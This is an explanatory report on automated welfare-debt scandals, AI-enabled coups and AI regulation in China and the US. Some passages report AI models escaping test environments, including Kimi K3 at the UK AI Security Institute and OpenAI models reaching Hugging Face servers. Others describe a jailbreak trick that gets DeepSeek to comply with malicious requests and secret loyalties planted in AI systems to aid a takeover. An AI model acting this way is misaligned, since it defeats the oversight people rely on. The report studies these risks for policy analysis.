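Australians on unemployment or student benefits reported their income every fortnight, and the government paid them less in fortnights when they earned above a set amount. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the government compared these reports with annual tax records. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, software spread the income in the tax records evenly over the period and billed the person for any apparent overpayment.

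This method, called income averaging, goes wrong whenever income is uneven. Austaxpolicy quotes Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, as saying she worked full-time for half the tax year and then claimed a student benefit. The figures below are invented but follow the same pattern. They assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight.

| A$ per fortnight | 13 fortnights of work | 13 fortnights of study |
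|---|---|---|
| Actual income | 2,000 | 0 |
| Averaged income | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | 450 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | 150 |

The student reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but the software bills her A$300 for each fortnight of study, or A$3,900 in all. Fewer than 3% of young people who earned anything while on benefits had a stable income over the year.

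Officials had good reason to expect this. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 internal analysis in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. Government lawyers warned the same year that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging and said the method of calculation would not change.

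The Royal Commission's overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains how automation removed a practical limit. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week and deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off them.

By January 2017, newspapers were full of reports of wrong debts, and the Commission thinks the government should have dropped or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, ministers attacked the critics. Officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose report that April accepted that the debts were accurate on the information available. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

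An administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those individual cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so few other claimants knew about them. If only 1% of people appeal and all of them win, an agency that behaves this way still keeps 99% of the money.

Two claimants took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. By the time of the second case, Amato's, the government's most senior legal adviser had also concluded that averaging was not enough. The government settled in November, agreed to a court declaration against averaging, and stopped using it to raise debts.

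According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It promised refunds in 2020 and paid a further A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen, some of which suggested that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or didn't care. The documents allowed the victims to reopen the case, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. SBS reports that about 125,000 people will share it, or roughly A$3,500 each after the litigation funder's fee. The last payments are due in July 2028.

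Money can't repair all the harm. The court noted many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the new settlement covers some bereaved relatives. No official faces prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that two senior officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading colleagues or the Ombudsman, but that too little admissible evidence existed for criminal charges. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, the commission cleared four other people, including former prime minister Scott Morrison. Morrison had approved the proposal as social services minister.

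### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office helped parents pay for childcare and reclaimed the money from those it thought were ineligible. Between 2004 and 2019, it ordered parents to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A family that had received €10,000 could owe all of it for failing to prove that it had paid its own small share of the fees. From 2013, software scored applications by risk to help officials choose which to check. The office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though the debts may not have caused every removal.

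The Dutch national ombudsman criticized the tax office in 2017. Over the next two years, a lawyer for the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed the rest of the scandal. The courts were little help until late in the affair. Verfassungsblog (2021) explains that the country's highest administrative court applied the repayment rules strictly for years and did not begin to consider whether a repayment was proportionate until 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the scandal an "unparalleled wrong" and found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, as DutchNews.nl (2020) reported. The government resigned the next month.

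Compensation has been generous but slow. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) reports 69,577 applicants and 43,753 recognized victims by the end of 2025. Nearly all victims had received at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. About 14,740 of them had failed an initial check and were recognized only after a fuller review. Applicants had also lodged 19,903 objections, of which officials had settled 11,200.

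The government may also have compensated many people who were not victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), officials had warned that some recipients were not victims, and sources told the newspaper NRC that there were at least 20,000 such recipients. If so, the mistake cost at least €600 million. Requiring little proof can help a government pay victims sooner, but it also leads the government to pay more people who are not victims.

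### Two faster corrections

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, in March 2020, and ministers promised to use its data only to trace infections. On 4 January 2021 a minister told parliament that an existing law also allowed the police to obtain the data for criminal investigations. The police had already used the data in a murder case. The minister in charge of the app said he had overlooked that law when he made his promise, and that a member of the public had alerted him to it the previous October. After public criticism, parliament passed a law on 2 February that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

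The health codes in the Chinese province of Henan did more harm. Four rural banks there froze their customers' deposits in April 2022, and many customers planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. In June their health codes turned red, which was supposed to mean that they might have Covid. A person with a red code couldn't take a train or enter most public buildings, and might have to go into quarantine.

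The depositors posted their red codes online, and the story spread so widely that even Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Communist Party newspaper, objected. On 22 June the city's Party discipline body announced that officials had turned 1,317 depositors' codes red and that it had punished five officials. The depositors still didn't have their money, and on 10 July hundreds of them protested outside a branch of the central bank, where men in plain clothes beat them. The next day the authorities announced that they would start to repay the smaller deposits.

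| System | People affected | Who exposed it | Time from exposure to correction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 wrongly billed | Claimants, journalists and welfare groups | Almost three years | Refunds and A$587 million in settlements |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 43,753 recognized victims | Parents' lawyer, ombudsman, legislators and journalists | About two years | Usually at least €30,000 each |
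| TraceTogether | Most residents lost some promised privacy | The government, in parliament | Four weeks | A law limiting police use |
| Henan health codes | 1,317 barred from travelling | Depositors | About ten days | Five officials punished |

The two less accountable governments corrected their systems much faster, partly because they had less to put right. Changing a health code back costs nothing, while ending Robodebt meant refunding A$751 million and admitting that ministers had been wrong for years. The comparison also leaves out any abuses that never became public, which may be more common where journalists and courts are weaker.

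Leaders in Singapore and China also had their own reasons to act, because both governments needed people to keep trusting and using their pandemic apps. The depositors had no independent court or inquiry that could establish who had given the orders. A weakly accountable government can fix a problem quickly when its leaders benefit, but the people harmed can do little if its leaders have no such incentive.

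### What courts, journalists and inquiries changed

In Australia and the Netherlands, people outside the government eventually stopped the policy and won compensation. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) calls the Dutch failings serious and systemic but concludes that the mechanisms of the rule of law did eventually work. That conclusion is fair, but for some parents this happened 15 years after the harm began.

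Much of the delay occurred because many of the victims were poor, they faced the agency one at a time, and officials had labelled them as cheats. Stockholm's drivers could vote on their toll, but benefit claimants faced politicians who could win votes by being tough on them. Accountability can therefore vary within a country as much as capacity does, and a national score for courts and elections may be a poor guide to whether a welfare recipient can challenge a computer's decision.

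The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear way to challenge automated decisions, a body to audit those decisions, publication of important tribunal rulings, and a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has carried out the recommended changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. But the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, warned that the public service's ability to prevent another such scheme would depend on the will of the government of the day.

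### Fewer failures, or better hidden ones?

A capable administration might also keep its failures out of sight. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares AI systems that filter and summarize information for officials with the chancellors of imperial China, who gained power by controlling what reached the emperor. Niu tests one implication of this idea in ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a database of AI failures compiled from public reports. In simplified form, the main result is:

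V = C + T − 1.004D

V is the chance that the database includes at least one AI failure for a country in a given year. C covers lasting differences between countries, and T is a trend over time. D is the country's score for online government services in the previous year, on a scale from 0 to 1. A country whose score rises by 0.1 is about 10 percentage points less likely to have a recorded failure the next year.

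The estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant at the 5% level. A second method gave a significant result, but it could use only 48 observations from six countries. Among countries with any failures, better online services had no clear link with the number of failures per person.

Even a precise estimate wouldn't show whether failures became rarer or less visible. Suppose a country has 100 failures a year and 10% become public, so the database records ten. If better administration halves the number of failures, the database will record five. It will also record five if there are still 100 failures but officials halve the share that becomes public. Niu acknowledges this and concludes only that the pattern is compatible with hidden failures.

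The database is also weak for this purpose because it includes failures by private companies, such as self-driving car crashes. Having a good website gives a government no obvious way to keep those crashes out of the news.

Niu uses Robodebt and the Dutch scandal to argue that harm can grow while few problems are reported. The Dutch case fits this argument well, but Robodebt was widely reported within months of its full launch. Its victims still could not make the government stop it for almost three more years.

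Auditors could check a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone had complained, to tell whether failures were rarer or just hidden. The 2014 comparison of averaged and hand-calculated debts came close to such an audit. It revealed the problem before the scheme began, but the people who saw the result worked for the department that wanted the savings.

### AI and the narrow corridor

Robodebt used simple division rather than AI. More capable systems could take over decisions that still require an official's judgement, allowing governments to make fuller use of powers that a shortage of staff now limits.

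*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines what might follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every decision-making task. It starts from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only where the state and society are both strong enough to restrain each other. They call a state that society can't control a "despotic Leviathan", and a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights an "absent Leviathan". The corridor lies between the two.

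AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could let a government watch everyone and enforce every rule, which no police force has enough officers to do. Or it could make companies and other private groups more capable than the state, so that people stop relying on the state and it can no longer govern. Bullock and colleagues expect these pressures to work through three changes: AI would take over individual officials' decisions, agencies would reorganize around automated systems, and citizens would influence their governments in new ways.

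One objection is that the theory is hard to prove wrong because it allows for both too much state power and too little. Nobody can measure where the corridor's edges are, so almost any outcome would seem to fit. The theory would be more useful if it predicted which pressure would be stronger in a particular country. The theory also describes whole societies, whereas Robodebt and the Dutch scandal happened in countries that most people would place safely inside the corridor.

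AI could also strengthen society. A person who got a Robodebt letter could have asked a chatbot to check the calculation and draft an appeal. If half the recipients had appealed instead of a few, the department could hardly have treated each loss as an isolated case. Bullock and colleagues' framework allows both state and society to grow stronger, but this depends on citizens having good AI tools and on agencies having to respond to citizens who use them.

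### Ruling without cooperative officials

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a more extreme danger. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and clerks, a leader would no longer need those people's cooperation. Today even a dictator needs it, and they can refuse orders, leak plans or desert. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament.

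Suppose an illegal plan needs 20 officials, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 20 go along with it is about 12%. If AI does most of the work, so that the plan needs only five officials, the chance that all five go along with it is 59%.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could help people seize power. A head of state could openly order that military and government AI systems obey him personally. Someone at an AI developer could give its systems a secret loyalty that outsiders fail to detect. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or influence the public. All three are possible in an established democracy, because its laws also depend on people being willing to enforce them.

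Critics can reply that human officials are an unreliable safeguard. Senior Australian officials went to great lengths to please their ministers, and officials in Zhengzhou turned health codes red to stop a protest. An AI system that consistently refused illegal orders might be a better check than either group. Davidson and his co-authors agree that developers should build such systems, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a leader or developer could secretly change them. Officials may also resist an order to fire on a crowd more than an order to send out letters, so everyday obedience doesn't prove they would help with a coup.

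A leader who replaced soldiers with AI would still need engineers, electricity and replacement chips, some of them from abroad. These engineers and suppliers could refuse to cooperate, but they would be far fewer than the soldiers and easier to watch or replace. The leader would also have to trust that the AI was loyal to him, which might be hard to verify. No leader has yet seized power this way, so the argument rests on past coups and on predictions about what AI will be able to do.

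Replacing officials would also leave fewer witnesses. The Robodebt inquiry questioned 115 people and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. An automated agency could record every instruction it received, and those records might be more complete than an official's memory. But they would help victims only if a court could force the government to hand them over.

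## How has China used central authority to govern AI?

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping heads. It also polices the rest of the Chinese internet. The CAC and other ministries can jointly issue national rules without a vote in the legislature, and courts are unlikely to overturn them.

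The CAC has used this power to make developers explain their chatbots to officials before releasing them to the public. The system grew out of controls on what people can read and post online, and it is still much better suited to controlling content than to finding dangerous abilities.

### How a chatbot gets its number

A company has to file with the CAC if its AI service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice covers almost any public chatbot. For a new model, the process runs roughly as follows:

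1. The developer tests its training data and the model's answers, and writes a safety assessment.
2. It sends this to the CAC's provincial office with its user agreement, its instructions for the people who label data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, tries out the model and passes the file to Beijing.
4. The CAC may test the model again or ask for changes. If satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.

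A 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a national standard that builds on it, required developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The 5% limit prevented developers from passing by making their models refuse anything that mentioned politics.

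Officials also ask their own questions. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that many were about politics and Xi. An employee of one company said that it failed the first time without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months.

The older algorithm registry covers systems such as those that choose which videos or products a person sees. A company has 10 working days after launch to file the algorithm's type, its purpose and a self-assessment of the risks. Officials then have 30 working days to register it. The public can see a short description but not the full assessment.

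A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register with a local office and display the model's name and number in the app or on its product page. The CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* gives the latest totals. Yicai's *124 More Generative AI Services Filed in July and August* (2026) and *988 Generative AI Services Filed by 30 June* (2026) give earlier ones.

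| Date in 2026 | Services filed nationally | Added in two months | Apps registered locally | Added in two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 988 | 120 | 598 | 68 |
| 31 August | 1,112 | 124 | 731 | 133 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 133 | 955 | 224 |

National filings grew at a nearly constant rate, while new local registrations more than tripled. One review of a model can therefore serve many products. This saves work, but a fault the reviewers miss could affect all those products, much like the pipe fault in France's reactors.

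The notices list only services that completed the process. The 133 new filings might have come from 140 applicants or from 400, so the totals don't show how strict the review is.

If a service produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the problem. Officials can issue a warning, order changes or suspend the service. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, from January 2026. A large company could easily afford that, so the threat of suspension probably matters more.

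The largest published enforcement figures come from a campaign against AI misuse. In June 2025 the CAC reported that the campaign's first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Mills reports that in April 2026 the CAC directed local officials to sanction the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image generator Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly. All three belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so the regulator doesn't only pursue small firms. But the penalties were warnings and orders to fix the problem.

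### One rule for each new product

China has mostly regulated AI one type of product at a time:

| Subject | In force from | Some of the main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File the algorithm, let users switch off personal recommendations, and don't use their data to overcharge them |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Label realistic fakes, verify users' identities, and get consent to edit a person's face or voice |
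| Generative AI | August 2023 | Assess safety before launch, keep out banned content, and respect privacy and copyright |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Put visible labels on AI content and hidden ones in the file |
| Human-like AI | July 2026 | Tell users that they are talking to a machine, and offer no virtual intimate relationships to minors |

The rules mix consumer protection with political control. The 2022 rules, for instance, require delivery platforms to protect drivers' rights when algorithms set their orders and pay, and require all platforms to promote "mainstream" values.

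The generative AI rules changed most between draft and final text. The April 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data and their models' answers were accurate. If a model produced banned content, the company would have had three months to retrain the model to prevent a recurrence. Companies and lawyers objected that no language model could meet such a standard. The final version, released in July, called for "effective measures" to improve accuracy and dropped the three-month deadline and the draft's own fines. It also exempted research and products not offered to the public in China.

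By then the economic planning agency and the science ministry, which both want the industry to grow, had joined the CAC in issuing the rules. Officials had corrected a bad draft quickly, before the rules did any harm. The correction also shows that officials listen to industry, which had influenced the previous set of rules as well. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, traced those rules' official term for deepfakes, "deep synthesis", to the internet company Tencent, which wanted a less alarming name. This fits Wu's view that companies act as co-regulators in China too.

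The labelling rules cover an image from the program that makes it to the website that shows it. The label must remain when a user downloads the file. Websites must check for the hidden label and add a warning if they suspect that AI made the content.

### What did central authority change?

The clearest gain from central authority has been speed. The generative AI rules took effect eight and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Baidu and several other Chinese companies opened their chatbots to the public about two weeks later. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could move quickly because it needed the agreement of only a few other ministries and because each set of rules was narrow. Sheehan has argued that writing the rules one set at a time also gave officials practice and reusable tools such as the registry.

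The government can also compel disclosure before anything goes wrong. If someone found a serious flaw in a filed model, officials could use the register to look up many of the apps that depend on it. A government without a register would have to ask the developer or wait for complaints.

A divided government could create the same register if its legislature passed one law, so central authority mainly affected how soon China got one. Using the register well takes state capacity, because officials have to understand the assessments they collect.

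China's central government has not passed a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, first put one on its legislative plan in 2023. TMTPost's *NDRC to Accelerate the AI Law* reported that on 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on it. The agency made much the same promise on 3 November, and Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that China still had no single national law devoted to AI.

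This is surprising if veto players are the main cause of delay, because China has hardly any. One likely reason is that a general law would have to settle questions narrow rules can avoid, such as which ministry is in charge and who pays when an AI system causes harm. The leadership may also prefer rules it can change in a few months. Central power speeds up what the leaders want soon, and they don't seem to have made this law a priority.

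According to ifeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026), the November announcement added that companies will get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which let them try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Developers will have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Officials will regularly review the rules and revise outdated ones, which would help against error lock-in if they do it honestly.

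A phrase from one of Xi's speeches shows how instructions pass through this system. On 17 July he called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to Xinhua's *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Control* (2026). ITHome's *Legislative Process for the AI Law to Speed Up* (2026) reports that the NDRC repeated the phrase two weeks later. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council used it in joint guidance in October.

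Every ministry and province can see from repetition at that level that the subject matters. But the October guidance is about economic growth. Yicai's *Full Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative* (2026) reproduces a passage from it that has several sentences on putting AI into cars, phones, humanoid robots and as many industries as possible, followed by one on monitoring and emergency response. That one sentence doesn't name an agency to run the emergency system or give a deadline for setting it up.

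### Political answers and dangerous abilities

Of the 31 risks in the 2024 standard, eight concern content that violates "core socialist values". These include inciting subversion and damaging the country's image, as well as terrorism and pornography. Nine more concern discrimination, and most of the rest cover commercial wrongdoing and personal rights such as privacy. Elsewhere in the standard, developers were asked to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but there was no pass mark for any of these.

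The pass marks it did set are appropriate for frequent, limited harms. If a model refuses 95% of requests for help with a weapon and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 phrasings has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A 5% failure rate might be tolerable for insults but would be reckless for instructions on making a pathogen.

The wider problem is that a company has to file for review if its service might influence the public, however weak the model is. A far more capable model that only the company's own researchers use is exempt, although it could already help them build the next model or break into other computers. Safety researchers worry a great deal about models at that stage. The filing system also reviews services within China, so it does little to control how people abroad use Chinese models that anyone can download.

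Testing by outsiders suggests that the political controls are stronger than the others. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it had tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The testers worked for a rival government, and the models are now old. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026. American models have escaped from tests too, but the incident shows that China's filing requirements haven't prevented such escapes.

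Chinese officials have been paying more attention to the danger of losing control of AI. AsiaOne traces this to a safety framework of September 2024, which accepted that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second version in 2025 added that AI's intelligence might increase suddenly. A national standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China released the third version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026). It extends the framework to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and to weaknesses in open-source models.

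These frameworks are guidance, and companies face no penalty just for ignoring them. The CAC and other agencies went somewhat further in May 2026 with guidelines for AI agents. The agencies asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, named "operational loss of control" as a risk, and called for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

China's system for checking political content may still prove useful for managing other risks. The CAC already has the legal right to demand test results, provincial staff who examine models, and the power to withhold a company's filing number. If it added a test for help with biological weapons, every company that files would have to comply. A government starting from nothing would need years to build such a system. So far, though, the CAC has mainly used its system to regulate what models say to the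 public.

### Zhang's pendulum

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang offers the best-known account of why Chinese regulation can be lax for years and then suddenly harsh. In *High Wire* (2024), she describes it as hierarchical, volatile and fragile. In her account, agencies take their cue from the top leaders. While the leaders want growth, an agency gains little by confronting a successful company, so problems build up. When the leaders become alarmed, every agency wants to look tough, and together they go too far. The leaders then ease off because of the damage to the economy, and the cycle can begin again.

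Her main evidence is the crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022. China's antimonopoly law dated from 2008, but regulators had barely used it against internet firms. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticized financial regulators. Days later they halted the stock listing of Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, which had expected to raise more than $34 billion. In December the antimonopoly regulator fined Alibaba 500,000 yuan, then the maximum, for not reporting a takeover. Four months later it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites.

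Other agencies joined in. In July 2021 the CAC had the ride-hailing app Didi removed from app stores, days after the company listed in New York. The same month the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring firms, dismissed 60,000 people. Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion. By spring 2022 the economy was slowing, and China's leaders began to promise technology companies support.

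Some of these actions had good reasons. Alibaba had restricted its merchants, and Ant had arranged huge numbers of loans while leaving nearly all the risk to banks. A divided government might have argued about both for a decade. Zhang criticizes the agencies for waiting too long and then moving all at once, with no independent court to tell them when a penalty was excessive. She calls this approach fragile because a campaign can badly hurt the economy and the people it was supposed to help.

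In a later article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang argues that AI is in the lenient part of this cycle. She thinks the rules give the public little protection and mostly serve to show companies that the government is on their side. The state has a stake in the companies' success because it invests in them, buys their products and supplies them with data and computing power. A report linked by Caixin describes a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, 6,000 times the maximum fine under the Cybersecurity Law. Strict regulation would delay the state's own projects, much as it would have delayed the old railway ministry's. Zhang warns that leniency could allow a serious accident, which her theory predicts would lead to a crackdown.

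China's regulation of AI has so far been calmer than Zhang's pendulum theory might suggest. The CAC has added rules every year or two, and filings have risen steadily. Regulators also stepped in much earlier than they did with internet platforms, so they have a better chance of noticing a problem before it becomes a crisis. However, the theory predicts calm until something frightens the leaders, and no Chinese AI accident has done that yet. The way regulators treat a leading Chinese developer after such an accident would be a better test of Zhang's view.

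### Does recentralization choke off experiment?

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey is more worried about stagnation. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he argues that central coordination helps a country catch up with others but hinders it once it has to discover something new. The Soviet Union put a man into space and then fell behind in computers. Japan was very good at improving manufacturing but less good at software. Frey sees a similar problem in China, which he thinks is giving more of its licences, loans and contracts to firms with the right political connections.

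Frey believes that the local policy experiments Heilmann described have dwindled as officials concentrate on pleasing Beijing. Many of them focus on numbers that are easy to report, such as patent counts. If a mayor's promotion depends on 1,000 new patents, trivial patents count as much as good ones and are much easier to get.

China's AI companies don't fit this argument easily. A November 2025 study by MIT and Hugging Face, cited by ifeng, found that Chinese open-source models accounted for 17.1% of downloads worldwide over the previous year, ahead of America's 15.8%. Frey answers that the most innovative firms are those with few political connections, such as DeepSeek, and that they remain vulnerable because the law doesn't protect them well. He could be right, but his argument is hard to test if he blames the system for failures and says successes happened despite it.

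Local governments still experiment with AI rules. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed their own AI regulations in 2022, and several cities are now trying out ethics reviews, as Xinhua reported in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The planned sandboxes would add variety. But the central government decides what may vary, so a city is unlikely to test, for example, whether a chatbot does less harm with fewer political restrictions. Wang and Yang's work showed mixed evidence on Chinese policy trials in general. For AI safety, Frey's warning matters most if provinces stop producing results that could discredit a national rule.

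### Working rules or a paper record?

China's approach looks better when judged by what it already enforces. Its companies have filed 1,245 services and follow national labelling rules, while the European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, and President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models is voluntary. Chinese officials also make this comparison. In *Who Takes the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?*, a commentary on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, Zhong Yan (2026) blames America's light regulation for a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. Zhong Yan also calls European regulation too strict for innovation.

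China, like Europe and California, has binding AI rules in force. Its rules on labelling and companion apps deal with harms that people already face. Officials and companies also learn things from a rule in force that they can't learn from a proposal.

Filing numbers also measure activity rather than results. Nobody outside the government can tell whether Chinese users encounter fewer scams, fakes or dangerous answers than they would without regulation. The April sanctions are mixed evidence. They show that the CAC enforces its labelling rules, but also that three very popular apps were breaking those rules seven months after they took effect.

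### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's essay *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

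The essay matters because officials across China read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks. It is also consistent with Xi's statement in July that AI must always remain under human control, and with the minister of state security's warning in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

It is weaker evidence that priorities have changed. The warning about survival takes up one sentence in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and autonomous weapons. The rest is mostly about slow international negotiations, poor countries' lack of access to AI, and US export controls, though it does not name the United States. The idea was also not new to Chinese officials, since an expert commentary on the CAC's website had already mentioned risks to human survival when explaining the 2025 framework.

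The essay doesn't call for slower development. A companion piece, *Qiushi*'s *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), calls for red lines but also for room for companies to experiment. It suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Some Chinese developers are working towards the process that the essay warns about. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea of self-improving AI very plain.

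An intelligence explosion would probably begin with a model that a company was using only internally, and the 2023 rules exempt such models. A rule requiring companies to report large training runs, or to test unreleased models for the ability to copy themselves, would be much better evidence of new priorities than any essay. The CAC and its partner ministries could probably write such a rule in a few months, as they did for chatbots. The disclosure of risks and incidents that the planning agency promised in November would be a step in that direction if it also covered unreleased models.

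## How have governments with divided or limited authority governed AI?

The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, had no general federal AI law in December 2026. States have passed some laws of their own, and federal politicians have spent much of the past two years arguing about whether to stop them. The European Union passed a general law but has postponed many of the law's requirements.

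### Fifty states and no national law

In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Much larger counts exist, but they are less informative. AI Law Tracker, a website for businesses, follows 1,288 "laws" but lists only eight states as enforcing any. In mid-2026, its list of key deadlines still included a Colorado law that the state had already replaced.

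California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is probably the most important state law on frontier models. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. China's filing system exempts such models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

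SB 53 mainly gives California information about AI development. It sets no minimum safety standard, and no official can use it to keep a model off the market. It defines a reportable loss of control as one that causes death or injury, so an incident in which a model only breaks into another company's servers may not count.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and made them liable for some disasters. He then asked a group of experts for advice and signed SB 53 the next year. The veto delayed legislation and led to a weaker law, though perhaps a better informed one.

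### Colorado changes its mind

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions about jobs, loans or housing did not discriminate. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, calling the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reports. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

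Senators then introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it 13 days later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Instead, a company must tell people when it uses such a system, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, let them correct false data and offer a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

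This may have been a correction or a surrender to industry. The governor had wanted to revisit the 2024 law since it passed, so xAI was not the only cause. But because the state never applied the law, nobody found out whether it would have reduced discrimination or merely produced paperwork. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the industry's deliberate effort is easy to show, but harm to the public is much harder to show.

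The replacement for the Colorado AI Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The attorney general has to finish the detailed rules by the same date. He held a hearing on 26 October (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups want more time to comply.

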